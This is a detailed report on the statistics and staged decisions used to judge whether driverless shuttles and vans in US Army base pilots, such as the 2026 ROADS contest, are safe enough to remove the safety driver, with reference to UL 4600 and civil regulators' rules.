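Soldiers on foot may be exposed to vehicles on a training area at night. At about 4:30 a.m. on 10 June 2026, a 27-ton Bradley armoured vehicle, which normally has a crew of three, ran over and killed a 29-year-old combat engineer working on foot during an exercise at Fort Irwin, California. KOAA's *Soldier who formerly served at Fort Carson dead after training accident* lists three Army bodies investigating the death, including the Combat Readiness Center and the Criminal Investigation Division.

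Early reports gave no cause beyond noting the poor visibility, so it is too early to claim that an automated driving system would have prevented the death. A programme that runs driverless vehicles on a training area at night should log how far away the system first detects each person on foot. It should also use cameras that work in the dark, so that the team can check the footage for people the system never detected.

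## Working out how much a clean test record proves

A vehicle that has never crashed in testing may be safe, or it may not have driven far enough to crash. A short calculation shows how high its crash rate could still be. In a supervised trial, that rate applies to the vehicle and its supervisor together.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. Its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team works out how high *p* could be before a clean series became as unlikely as 5%:

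*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After *n* clean trials, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The number of hidden faults used to check safety drivers, 59, comes from the same rule, since 3 ÷ 59 is about one in 20.

Road tests are measured in miles instead of runs. The Defense Innovation Unit plans pilot programs on bases as part of its *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)* contest, each lasting at least three to four months with a small fleet. Five vehicles that each drive 100 miles a day for 90 days would cover 45,000 miles.

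| Clean record | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 105 track runs, the minimum for covering every pair of test conditions | 2.9% of runs |
| 300 track runs | 1% of runs |
| A base pilot of 45,000 miles | One event per 15,000 miles |

These are upper limits, not estimates. The vehicle may be far better than its limit, but the record can't show it.

Each crash raises the limit, because the 3 becomes 4.7 after one crash and 6.3 after two. A pilot with one crash in 45,000 miles therefore supports only a limit of one crash per 9,500 miles. The fleet would have to reach about 71,000 miles in total, with no further crash, to get back to one per 15,000.

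The rule also explains why the 8,000 km shuttle trial could not support a rating of Remote. That rating requires the chance of a collision during the trial to be less than one in 1,000. To show this by driving alone, the team would need 3,000 clean trials of the same length, or 24 million km.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody has seen yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. A base should ask the same questions about its test log, because the crash count stays at zero if a shuttle scrapes a parked car at night and nobody checks the bodywork.

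### Comparison with human drivers

A limit of one event per 15,000 miles is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with. The table uses American figures for 2024. The vehicle counts come from a National Safety Council summary of government data, and the distance driven (3,294 billion miles) comes from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The last two columns use the rule of three.

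| Type of crash | Vehicles involved per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no worse | Time for the five-vehicle pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash reported to police | 332 | 0.9 million | 5 years |
| Crash with an injury | 93 | 3.2 million | 18 years |
| Fatal crash | 1.7 | 178 million | Nearly 1,000 years |

A 45,000-mile pilot with no police-reported crashes cannot rule out that the vehicle crashes 20 times as often as the average human-driven one. An average driver would have about an 86% chance of covering that distance without such a crash. A vehicle that crashes ten times as often would still have a 22% chance.

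The table counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a test fleet counts every crash involving one of its own vehicles. As Waymo explains, two cars that hit each other make one crash but two crashed vehicles, so dividing national crashes by national miles makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. The rates people usually quote count victims instead, and in 2024 they were 74 injuries and 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles.

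Drivers also fail to report many minor crashes to the police, while a test team should log every scrape. The National Safety Council estimates that 23.3 million vehicles were involved in crashes, including unreported ones. Based on that estimate, a vehicle that crashes about nine times as often as the average vehicle could still have completed the pilot without a crash.

A national average is a doubtful standard for a base. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with an injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the choice of city changes the standard more than threefold. The national average also includes alcohol-impaired drivers, who were involved in 30% of American road deaths in 2024, and the sober soldier whom a daytime shuttle replaces should be safer than the average driver. The best benchmark would be the number of accidents in the base's own log for ordinary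 cars and vans, divided by the miles on their odometers.

### Kalra and Paddock's calculation and the replies

The best-known version of this argument is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016). The paper calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the 2013 death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

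| Claim about deaths, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human one, after no deaths at all | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | About 500 years |

They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before releasing the vehicles. They also considered their figures optimistic, partly because the fatality rate for human drivers keeps changing. That rate has since returned almost to the value they used. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives an early estimate of 1.10 for 2025, so 275 million miles is still about right.

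One reply was that the calculation should include what engineers know about a vehicle before it drives its first mile. Bayesian statistics does this by starting with a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results. The danger is that an optimistic prior can influence the conclusion more than the test results do. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) used a conservative version, which takes the most pessimistic prior consistent with what the engineers can defend.

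That reply reworked a case in which Kalra and Paddock needed 5 billion miles, and assumed 43 deaths during testing. The classical and Bayesian methods all required a prohibitive distance. An expanded version, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), reached the same conclusion. Bayesian methods give a team a proper way to use other evidence, but they do not make up for the limited evidence from a short pilot.

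The biggest change since 2016 is the distance driven. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, close to the RAND figure. It counts about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from its benchmark for local human drivers. A difference that large is visible after fewer miles. At 71.1 million miles, Waymo had already recorded 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 117.

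Waymo's vehicles covered these miles after the company had removed the drivers, so the miles don't contradict Kalra and Paddock, who were concerned with proving safety before release. No pilot program on a base will come near that distance.

### Why the limit is often too generous

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but laps of a base are not independent. On a 5-mile loop, the pilot's 45,000 miles amount to 9,000 laps past the same kerbs. If the shuttle fails to detect people at one junction in low winter sun, thousands of summer laps will not reveal the fault. In the worst case, whether the shuttle fails depends entirely on the day's weather and light, so each day counts as one trial and the pilot contains only 90. The rule's upper limit on the failure rate would then be one day in 30.

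The 2.9% limit for the 105 track runs has a related weakness, because it applies to the whole mixture of conditions. For a combination of conditions that the team ran only once, a success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

Software updates shorten the record. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. If the developer updates the shuttle every 30 days, the version in use at the end has driven 15,000 miles, and the upper limit on its event rate is one per 5,000 miles. The strict view is probably too harsh for a change to the passenger display, but it is the safe assumption for a change to how the vehicle detects people or predicts their movements, and the developer should have to justify any exception.

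A shuttle can cover 10,000 miles of empty road without once having to give way, so high mileage on quiet roads doesn't test it much. The team can correct for this by counting encounters instead of miles. If people crossed in front of the shuttles 1,200 times during the pilot and every crossing went well without help, the limit is one failure per 400 crossings. If only 30 of those crossings were at night, the limit at night is one failure per ten crossings, which the total mileage would not show.

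### What the supervisor's brake hides

A supervisor who brakes in time prevents a crash that the team would have counted, so a crash-free record can't support a claim about how safe the vehicle is on its own.

Suppose the pilot ends with no crashes and 40 interventions, and a review finds that the shuttle would have hit something in six of them. The best estimate is then that the shuttle would crash once per 7,500 miles without a supervisor, with a 95% upper limit of once per 3,800 miles. The crash count alone would have given an upper limit of one per 15,000 miles, which is half the best estimate of the unsupervised crash rate.

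Kalra and Paddock noted that developers already analysed such events afterwards to work out what the vehicle would have done. Engineers now usually do this by *counterfactual simulation*:

1. They rebuild the scene from the recordings, with everyone's position and speed just before the intervention.
2. They remove the supervisor's braking or steering.
3. They let the same software version drive on in the simulator.
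4. They have simulated people and vehicles respond to it.
5. They record whether a collision follows, and at what speed.

The fourth step is the weak one, because nobody knows what the other person would have done. Suppose a safety driver brakes when a shuttle 2 metres wide, travelling at 24 km/h, is 10 metres from a soldier who has just stepped into its path. Without braking, the shuttle would have reached him in 1.5 seconds. Walking at 1.4 m/s, he would have covered 2.1 metres in that time and got clear by 10 cm, but the shuttle would have hit him if he had hesitated for half a second.

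One simulated run is therefore close to a guess. The team should vary the person's speed, hesitation and direction, as Volvo did with 20 versions of the Tempe crash, and report the share of versions that end in a collision. If 8 of 20 do, the event counts as 0.4 of a crash. The accuracy of this figure depends on the versions chosen, so the team should choose them before seeing any results.

The simulator may also make the vehicle seem safer than it is. If it gives the software everyone's true position, it removes any detection error that made the supervisor brake. When poor detection caused an intervention, the engineers should replay the original sensor data or recreate the event on a closed course with a dummy.

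### Miles per intervention

Developers often publish a simpler figure, the average distance between interventions. California made this figure public for many companies. *Certified Control* calls it crude because it includes interventions that had nothing to do with safety. The ROADS contest asks bidders to increase "mean miles between disengagements" and to avoid pedestrians and other obstacles reliably.

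The number of miles per intervention depends heavily on the supervisor. Two crews might each drive 10,000 miles. One intervenes 50 times, always early and as a precaution, while the other intervenes five times, always at the last moment to avoid hitting someone. The second crew would report 2,000 miles per intervention and the first only 200, despite the second vehicle's five near misses. Errors that a supervisor misses raise the figure further because they don't lead to an intervention.

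A prize makes this worse, because a safety driver who knows that each takeover loses the company points has a reason to wait. The organisers could reduce this pressure by counting only takeovers that an independent reviewer judges were needed to avoid harm, and by never penalising an early one.

Distance per event is also a misleading scale for progress. In an example Waymo repeats from a checklist of research practices, going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash looks the same as going from 250,000 to 500,000, since each adds 250,000 miles. But the first cuts the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%. Reporting events per million miles avoids the confusion.

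### Weighting hard scenarios by how often they occur

A team can learn more from 300 well-chosen track runs than from months of quiet driving if it knows how often the situation arises on the base. The calculation adds up the situations:

*crashes per mile = (how often situation A occurs per mile × chance of a crash in A) + the same for B, C and so on*

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle once every 10,000 miles on the shuttle's route. The team stages this 300 times at distances where the shuttle can stop, with no failures, so the chance of a crash in each such encounter is below about 1%. The shuttle should then hit a child in this way no more than about once per million miles. The 45,000-mile pilot supported a limit no lower than one event per 15,000 miles.

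The improvement depends on three things that the track can't confirm. The dummy has to look like a child to the sensors. The estimate of once in 10,000 miles has to be right; if the true figure is once in 2,000, the limit worsens to one crash per 200,000 miles. The list of situations also has to be complete. With 20 such situations, each arising once in 10,000 miles, the combined limit is one crash per 50,000 miles, but a situation missing from the list adds nothing to that sum, however dangerous it is.

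Simulators can produce the mixture of situations automatically. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware.Universe, the free driving system that failed most of Mcity's skill tests, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated natural traffic over 936 hours. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, similar to the rate of once every 330 miles in Mcity's own traffic test.

The researchers estimate this at about 2,000 times the human rate. Their human figure, 1.86 per million miles, matches the national count of crashes rather than of crashed vehicles. Using the rate per vehicle lowers the ratio to about 1,250. The conclusion about the software stays the same, but the difference would matter for a vehicle close to the human level. As in the Mcity test, the software received everyone's true position, so the rate excludes detection errors.

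### Near-miss measures

Near misses happen much more often than crashes, so a short pilot can measure their rate. Three measures suit a base shuttle:

- *Time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed. A shuttle at 24 km/h that is 10 metres from a standing soldier has 1.5 seconds.
- *Required deceleration* is how hard the vehicle must brake to stop in time. In the same example it is 2.2 m/s². At 40 km/h with the same 1.5 seconds left, it is 3.7 m/s², so time to collision alone can make the faster vehicle look no worse.
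- *Post-encroachment time* is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. It catches a shuttle that passes just behind a pedestrian, where the time to collision may never become short.

None of them works well for someone walking alongside the shuttle, since the gap is barely closing. The team should also log the sideways distance and how fast the shuttle passes.

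The team must observe about 96 near misses to estimate their rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula. If the shuttles have a near miss every 500 miles, that takes 48,000 miles, roughly the pilot's total mileage. Estimating human drivers' rate of fatal accidents with the same precision would take billions of miles.

It is hard to estimate injuries from near misses. A ratio such as one injury per 1,000 near misses may hold for human drivers but not for software. Software can routinely pass close to people while under good control, or it can keep a generous distance from everyone it detects and drive straight at a person it does not detect. A fall in near misses is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that injuries would fall equally.

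A comparison with human driving on the same road is more convincing. Before the pilot, soldiers can drive the shuttles by hand for a few weeks with the sensors recording. The team then applies the same near-miss thresholds to these recordings and those from the pilot. It should also count the supervisor's interventions, because a takeover that turned a crash into a comfortable stop would otherwise be missing from both the crash and near-miss records.

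### Evidence from other fleets

A base could add another fleet's miles to its own. Waymo's record is the strongest available, and it includes insurance claims as well as the company's own crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of those claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the average driver.

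That record covers only Waymo's vehicles, so another developer can't use it as evidence for its own shuttle. Even for Waymo's vehicles, only part of the record would apply on a base. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts warn the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall. The record also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it.

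Insurers have long faced the same problem with new customers who have little claims history. They use *credibility weighting*, which blends the customer's own record with that of similar customers and gives the customer's own record more weight as it grows. A simple version for the base counts each mile driven elsewhere as a fraction of a base mile. Suppose the same shuttle, with the same software, has driven 5 million clean miles elsewhere without a supervisor, and the base pilot was clean with no interventions.

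| Value of an outside mile | Total in base miles | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45,000 | One event per 15,000 miles |
| One-hundredth of a base mile | 95,000 | One per 32,000 miles |
| One-tenth of a base mile | 545,000 | One per 182,000 miles |

The chosen fraction matters far more than anything measured on the base, and it cannot be calculated with a formula. The team should therefore show the accepting official the whole table and explain why it thinks the other roads resemble those on the base.

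Sometimes a developer hands over its crash reports but not its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly works around this by comparing the mix of crash types with the mix for human drivers, which requires no mileage. If pedestrians are involved in a third of a shuttle's crashes but a much smaller share of human drivers' crashes on similar roads, the team knows to examine how the shuttle handles pedestrians. But the method cannot measure crash rates. One fleet could crash a hundred times as often as another and have the same mix, so the base should make sharing mileage a condition of the contract.

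## Deciding when to remove a safeguard or move to open roads

Someone has to decide whether the mileage, interventions and track results justify removing the safety driver. Programmes usually split this into several smaller decisions, an approach called *staged release*. The vehicle starts with all safeguards in place, and the programme removes them one at a time, using evidence from each stage to decide on the next.

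### The usual stages

| Stage | Evidence to demand before it starts | Who decides | What sends the programme back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People drive the vehicle to map the route | A risk assessment of the route; normal braking and steering under manual control | The base commander | A changed road layout, which the team must map again |
| 2. The software drives with a safety driver aboard | Closed-course results, a working emergency stop, drivers who pass the hidden-fault test and a safety release | The official who accepts the residual risk, with the agreement of the command whose soldiers walk the route | An unexplained failure to detect a person or to stop |
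| 3. A remote supervisor watches and nobody is at the wheel | A review of every intervention; safe stops without help; tests of the radio link and the remote supervisors | The same official, or a more senior one if the risk rating rises | A collision, a near miss with a person or a lost link that did not stop the vehicle |
| 4. The vehicle uses wider routes | Tests of each new junction, surface and radio dead zone | The same official, with the base commander | An error that the new roads caused |
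| 5. The vehicle uses open roads | Experience in similar traffic, plus whatever the civil regulator requires | The developer and the regulator | A serious crash, a recall or a suspended permit |

A programme can swap stages 3 and 4. Widening the route first is often safer, because a safety driver is still aboard when the vehicle meets each new junction. The programme should avoid making both changes in the same week, because staff would not know which one had caused a failure.

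### Early shuttles at Fort Bragg and Fort Carson

The US Army went through the first two stages at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, with two electric shuttles that looked like large golf carts. They carried injured and chronically ill soldiers from their barracks to Womack Army Medical Center. Brooks (2017), in *Driverless shuttle at Fort Bragg paving the way for Army innovation*, says the pilot began in 2015. Price (2017), in *Army Shuttles Driving Themselves At Fort Bragg*, says the shuttles began operating in 2016, which may be when they started carrying passengers.

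At first people drove the shuttles while a computer calculated what it would have done. Engineers compared the two and adjusted the software. Developers call this *shadow mode*. The software doesn't control the shuttle, so its mistakes endanger nobody, but engineers also can't observe the results of its decisions. If it would have braked two seconds later than the human, for example, they have to simulate what would have followed, because the human's braking has already changed the scene. A disagreement also doesn't show whether the human or the software was right.

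In spring 2017, with permission from the base's leaders, the developer Robotic Research let the software drive with a safety driver aboard. By then, the pilot program had completed close to 1,000 trips on a route of about a third of a mile, or roughly 330 miles. Even if the software had driven all those miles without an error, that record could not have ruled out an error rate of one per 110 miles. People had driven many of the miles, so the actual evidence was weaker. Officials nevertheless expected to remove the safety driver after a few months.

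Price's ride shows a problem they needed to settle first. The shuttle met a car that had right of way but didn't move, and stopped twice before the car turned. Officials joked to Brooks that the shuttle couldn't recognize when another driver was waving it through. With a safety driver aboard, the delay is a few seconds, but an empty shuttle could block the road to a hospital.

The project's leaders also hoped, by the end of 2017, to replace the carts with large vans, add automated wheelchair boarding and extend the route to busier roads. A van is heavier than a golf cart and has different blind spots, so the carts' record would have been little evidence of the vans' safety. The methods and some of the software are transferable to other programs, but the safety record is much less so, although an Army engineer told Brooks that "everything we're doing is transferable." Both reports date from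 April 2017, when the project was still planning to remove the driver, so they don't show whether it ever ran driverless trips.

Fort Carson's shuttles had a longer route and few passengers. BUSRide described a yearlong pilot with a safety operator aboard and cameras along the road. However, the service ran from September 2020 to March 2021 on a 3.1-mile route, according to Government Technology's *Autonomous Mobility Pilots Show Opportunities and Shortfalls*. US Ignite's *Fort Carson Smart Transportation Testbed* describes it as part of a $4 million Army-funded programme.

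According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, planners designed an evening loop from the barracks to the shops and gym because the base's ordinary shuttle stopped at 6 p.m. In a Colorado winter, an evening service runs mostly in the dark. The route also had challenging intersections and heavy traffic, according to US Ignite's *Mountain Express Automated Shuttle*. The service was therefore most needed in conditions that a cautious team would have left until last.

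Only 204 people rode the shuttle during the pilot, about one a day. The organisers changed the route several times to attract more riders, and US Ignite's chief executive advised other operators not to commit too firmly to one route. That advice suits an ordinary bus service, but each change to a driverless vehicle's route adds untested road, so the team should treat even a small one as a stage 4 decision.

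### Taking the driver out

In the earlier base shuttle example, removing the safety driver would raise the risk from Serious back to High, so a more senior official would have to accept it. A local manager's signature would probably not be enough.

A remote supervisor can restore some of the lost protection, but only by watching that one vehicle continuously. Before the first trip with nobody at the wheel, the deciding official could ask for the following:

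- The team has reviewed every intervention under the current software, and has fixed and retested the cause of any that would have ended in a collision.
- On a closed course with nobody aboard, the vehicle has stopped safely after each failure that the team could inject.
- The remote supervisors have passed the hidden-fault test using the same screens and radio link.
- Base police, firefighters and gate guards know how to stop the vehicle, approach it and move it.
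- Someone can reach a stranded or injured passenger within a stated time.

Developers often make their first driverless runs where few people are present. In 2024, Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, ran a truck with nobody aboard at up to 65 mph on a closed course in Texas. Around the end of that year, Kodiak Robotics began hauling sand on private oilfield roads in the same state, using trucks with nobody in the cab. Such runs can expose problems that a safety driver would have corrected, such as a vehicle that stops for a tumbleweed and does not start moving again. They are weak evidence of how a vehicle will behave around pedestrians, who are rare on oilfield roads.

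An intermediate step is to put an employee in the front passenger seat, as Tesla did when it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. That person can see the road without video delay and press a stop button, but usually can't steer. A base could use this arrangement for a few weeks, provided the team repeats the hidden-fault test from that seat.

### Going back a stage

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

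Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the suspension in effect sent it back from stage 5 to supervised testing. In 2024 the company went back further and had people drive its cars by hand to map roads in Phoenix, then let the software drive with safety drivers aboard. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

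Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, but not when a person is under the vehicle. A base should therefore test what its shuttle does after a collision that leaves a dummy underneath it. It should also require the developer to hand over the full recording of any serious event the same day, because officials can't judge a vehicle from a partial account.

Before each stage begins, the team should agree on what would trigger a return to an earlier stage, and that return should be automatic once a trigger occurs. To move forward again, the team should meet the same conditions as for restarting tests after an incident.

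### The ROADS trials

The Defense Innovation Unit and the Army opened the $30 million ROADS contest on 22 May 2026. It applies these stages to ordinary cars and vans. Most of the Pentagon's non-tactical vehicles sit idle for 22 or 23 hours a day, so a smaller fleet that people can summon by phone might do the same work.

The Defense Innovation Unit divided the contest into three phases:

1. **Proposals.** Companies had until 8 June to submit at most 15 slides. Evaluators judged how well each idea fitted the problem, whether it was technically feasible and how innovative it was.
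2. **Demonstrations.** Up to ten companies could show their vehicles at their own facilities, for up to $500,000 each.
3. **A pilot on a base.** The chosen companies bring a small fleet for three to four months or longer, and can earn up to $10 million.

The contest may lead to large purchases, and the solicitation calls for companies that can deliver up to 1,000 vehicles within a year of the contest's end. A company can describe its safety design in fifteen slides but cannot prove that it works, and it chooses the roads for a demonstration at its own site. Most of the independent evidence therefore has to come from the pilot.

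Published counts of teams and vehicles differ. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) refers to five companies, but two of the five are partnerships, so there are five teams made up of seven companies.

| Team | Base |
|---|---|
| Applied Intuition | Fort Benning |
| Forterra and May Mobility | Fort Benning |
| Perrone Robotics | Fort Benning |
| Overland AI and Gatik | Fort Hood, by elimination |
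| Bot Auto | Fort Hood, by elimination |

RBC-Ukraine, relaying an Army release, names the three teams at Fort Benning and gives the number of vehicles as both five and six. An Army photograph shows five arriving on 4 November, but the plan calls for six, four electric and two hybrid. The simplest explanation is that the sixth had not yet arrived.

Two of the teams have done this before. Perrone Robotics supplied the driving system at Fort Carson, and Forterra, then called Robotic Research, built the Fort Bragg shuttles. An earlier plan for Fort Benning, Columbus State University's *Fort Benning Taxi Service*, proposed replacing little-used government vehicles with automated taxis.

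At Fort Benning, the vehicles keep to paved, pre-approved routes that avoid tactical compounds, the airfield and ammunition points. People were to drive them manually for the first two to three weeks, collecting video and position data. Automated driving and safety tests then run until the end of 2026. Charles Auer, who heads the pilot there, said each vehicle would undergo "rigorous testing with a safety driver on board" before any driverless operation. Nieberg gives no comparable schedule for Fort Hood.

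When Nieberg's report appeared on 11 November, the vehicles had been at Fort Benning for a week and were still mapping the site, so there were no safety results. There will be few by the end of 2026. If mapping ends in late November and each team runs two vehicles for 100 miles a day each, each driving system will cover about 8,000 miles by the new year. Without a single crash, that would support an upper limit of one crash per 2,700 miles. Adding the three teams' miles together would not help, because they use different software. A pilot of three to four months would run into February or March 2027 and produce a better but still short record.

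The solicitation says that companies will expand the vehicles' autonomy "as the safety case matures". This is the right principle, but it doesn't define maturity or say who judges it. It also asks companies to minimise their training time on site, which encourages them to move quickly. Each base should write down its own criteria for removing a safeguard or moving to open roads, and name a reviewer whose career doesn't depend on the contest.

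The base also needs to know what kind of system it has received. Companies with a credible path to Level 4 within 12 to 24 months could enter the contest with "Level 2+" systems. This is an industry label for advanced driver assistance that J3016 does not define. The base can't remove the safety driver from a Level 2 system, however good its record is. The contest also asks for "teleoperation fallback for edge cases", which may mean a remote assistant instead of a supervisor.

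### Should a base go first?

One benefit of taking part, according to the Defense Innovation Unit, is the chance to validate Level 4 driving on a base without a driver, "potentially preceding regulatory clearance for public roads". Soldiers and their families could then encounter driverless vehicles before the public does.

There is a reasonable argument for this order. NCMS, a US manufacturing research consortium, describes bases as ideal for such tests because they have fewer uncontrollable variables than public roads. A commander can close a street, lower the speed limit or keep the vehicles off the road when children walk to school. Robotic Research's project manager told Price in 2017 that the more controlled setting would let bases use the technology sooner. Residents also benefit. One soldier who had lost a leg used the Fort Bragg shuttle at least twice a week, and officials said the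 service had reduced missed medical appointments.

The objection is that the developer gains the early driverless miles while residents bear the early risk. A child on a bicycle hasn't agreed to take that risk, and a trainee may find it hard to refuse a ride that a sergeant has ordered. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 *Feres* ruling, soldiers injured by the vehicle while on duty generally can't sue the federal government. Many will assume that someone has checked that the vehicle is safe. The same soldier told Brooks, "They wouldn't let us get into it if it wasn't safe."

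The case for using driverless vehicles on bases before public roads depends on the commander using the controls that a base offers. That case is strong for a driverless van on a closed road at 10 mph. But on a street of family housing, with the gates open to visitors and delivery drivers, the base has little more control than a town. There, it should require at least as much evidence as a city would for a street with as many pedestrians. Residents should also know the routes and hours, have an alternative to riding in the vehicles, and be able to read the incident log.

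### Building a safety case with UL 4600

The best-known American standard for safety cases of this kind is UL 4600, *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. The safety-standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and the engineer Philip Koopman led the drafting. It covers products that operate without human supervision, so it suits the decision to remove the driver better than the supervised trial that comes before. That trial needs its own safety case, centred on the people who are supposed to intervene.

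UL 4600 lists the subjects that a safety case must address, such as the operating conditions, how the software was trained, maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby, along with common mistakes in arguing about each. The developer must cover each required subject or justify leaving it out. This makes the standard a useful checklist for base staff who have never read a safety case. However, it sets no required mileage or pass mark for tests, so two developers could both follow it and reach very different levels of safety.

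The team starts with one claim that is narrow enough to test. For a base shuttle, the claim might be that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the hospital route, by day, at no more than 24 km/h, with a remote supervisor and nobody at the wheel. The team has to define "acceptably safe" with a number or a comparison, such as no more injuries per mile than the base's own drivers cause. It then divides the claim into smaller ones until test results or documents can support each one.

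| Smaller claim | Evidence | A question that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops for people who cross its path | 300 staged crossings with dummies and 1,200 real ones | How many of those people were crouching, or in camouflage against a hedge? |
| It runs only in its approved conditions | Tests of the map limits and of driving at dusk | What happens if fog arrives halfway through a trip? |
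| It stops safely after a failure | Injected faults on a closed course | Is it safe to stop across the ambulance entrance? |
| The remote supervisor catches what the software misses | 59 hidden faults, all corrected | Did the supervisors know that a test was under way? |
| The team will notice if any of this ceases to be true | Warning measures and stop rules | Who can halt the service if the contractor disagrees? |

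Teams most easily neglect the last claim. UL 4600 calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the team has assumed in the case that the shuttle leaves at least 1.5 metres when it passes people. If it passes one person in 50 more closely than that, the assumption is false even though nobody has been hurt, and the team should revise the case before relying on it again.

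### Attacking the safety case

Developers write safety cases to obtain approval, so they tend to collect evidence that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the safety case's writers had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. People may likewise assume that a shuttle is safe because it has driven round a base for a year without a crash.

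UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, though the assessor doesn't have to come from an outside company. For a base, someone outside the developer is a better choice. The assessor can look for a counterexample to a claim, such as one recording of the shuttle failing to slow for a crouching soldier. The assessor can also check whether evidence is unreliable or out of date, for instance because it comes from an older software version. The hardest flaw to spot is sound evidence that doesn't support the conclusion. If the shuttle stopped for all 300 dummies but every dummy moved at walking pace, the tests don't show that it will stop for a running child.

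A review of this kind could proceed as follows:

1. Give the reviewers the raw logs and recordings, as well as the developer's summary.
2. Ask them to write down how the shuttle might kill someone even if everything in the case is true.
3. Let them choose some new closed-course tests and keep the details from the developer.
4. Record each objection, the developer's answer and the reviewers' opinion of the answer.
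5. Send every unresolved objection to the official who accepts the risk.

This process could go on forever, because a reviewer can always think of another hazard. The official can limit it by asking how often each situation arises on the route and how bad the result would be. By that standard, a soldier crossing at dusk deserves a test, but a meteorite strike is too rare to need one.

### What civil regulators ask for

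A developer that wants to take its vehicle off the base must meet civil rules, which differ mainly in whether an official approves the vehicle beforehand. These rules change often, so the table gives a date for each of the main ones.

| | Supervised trials | Driving with no driver | Closed-course evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No federal approval; states set their own conditions | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; designs that depart from federal standards, for example by omitting required controls, need an exemption | No general requirement to submit it |
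| California | A DMV permit | One permit for driverless testing and another for deployment; paid rides also need the utilities commission's approval | The developer must first test in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads |
| European Union | National authorities decide | Type approval under a regulation of 2022 | The approval authority or its technical service checks the vehicle on a track and on roads |
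| United Kingdom | Lawful with a driver or operator ready to take over, who may be outside the vehicle; a government code asks for a published safety case | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which ministers planned to bring fully into force in late 2027 | The code expects developers to test on closed roads or tracks first |
| China | Local permits under national rules of 2021 | National and city pilot schemes | Required before road tests, with checks by an independent body |
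| United Nations rules | Left to each country | Regulation 157 covers Level 3 on motorways; a wider regulation was due for a vote in June 2026 | Track tests, alongside an audit and road tests |

California has the most detailed American rules. For driverless testing, the developer needs a communication link to the vehicle, trained remote operators and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and must notify the local authorities. In April 2025 the state's DMV proposed also requiring a safety case and minimum test distances, including 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a car could drive without one. A developer should ask the DMV which provisions now apply and whether it would count any miles driven on a base.

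China's 2021 rules set a much lower minimum. A vehicle must complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of road tests in the intended area, with no traffic offence and no crash for which it was to blame, before it may carry passengers or goods in a demonstration. By the rule of three, 1,000 km without such a crash supports only the claim that the vehicle crashes less than once per 330 km. California's 50,000 miles, if free of crashes, would support a claim of less than one per 17,000 miles. Such minimums can keep out developers who have barely tested their vehicles, but neither distance is enough to show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver.

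The European Union's 2022 regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Nobody could demonstrate this by driving, because it would take about 30 million hours without a death. The developer has to argue that the vehicle meets the target using simulation, track tests and an audit of how the company manages safety, and then report what happens in service. Britain's 2024 Act instead requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher bar than the average driver.

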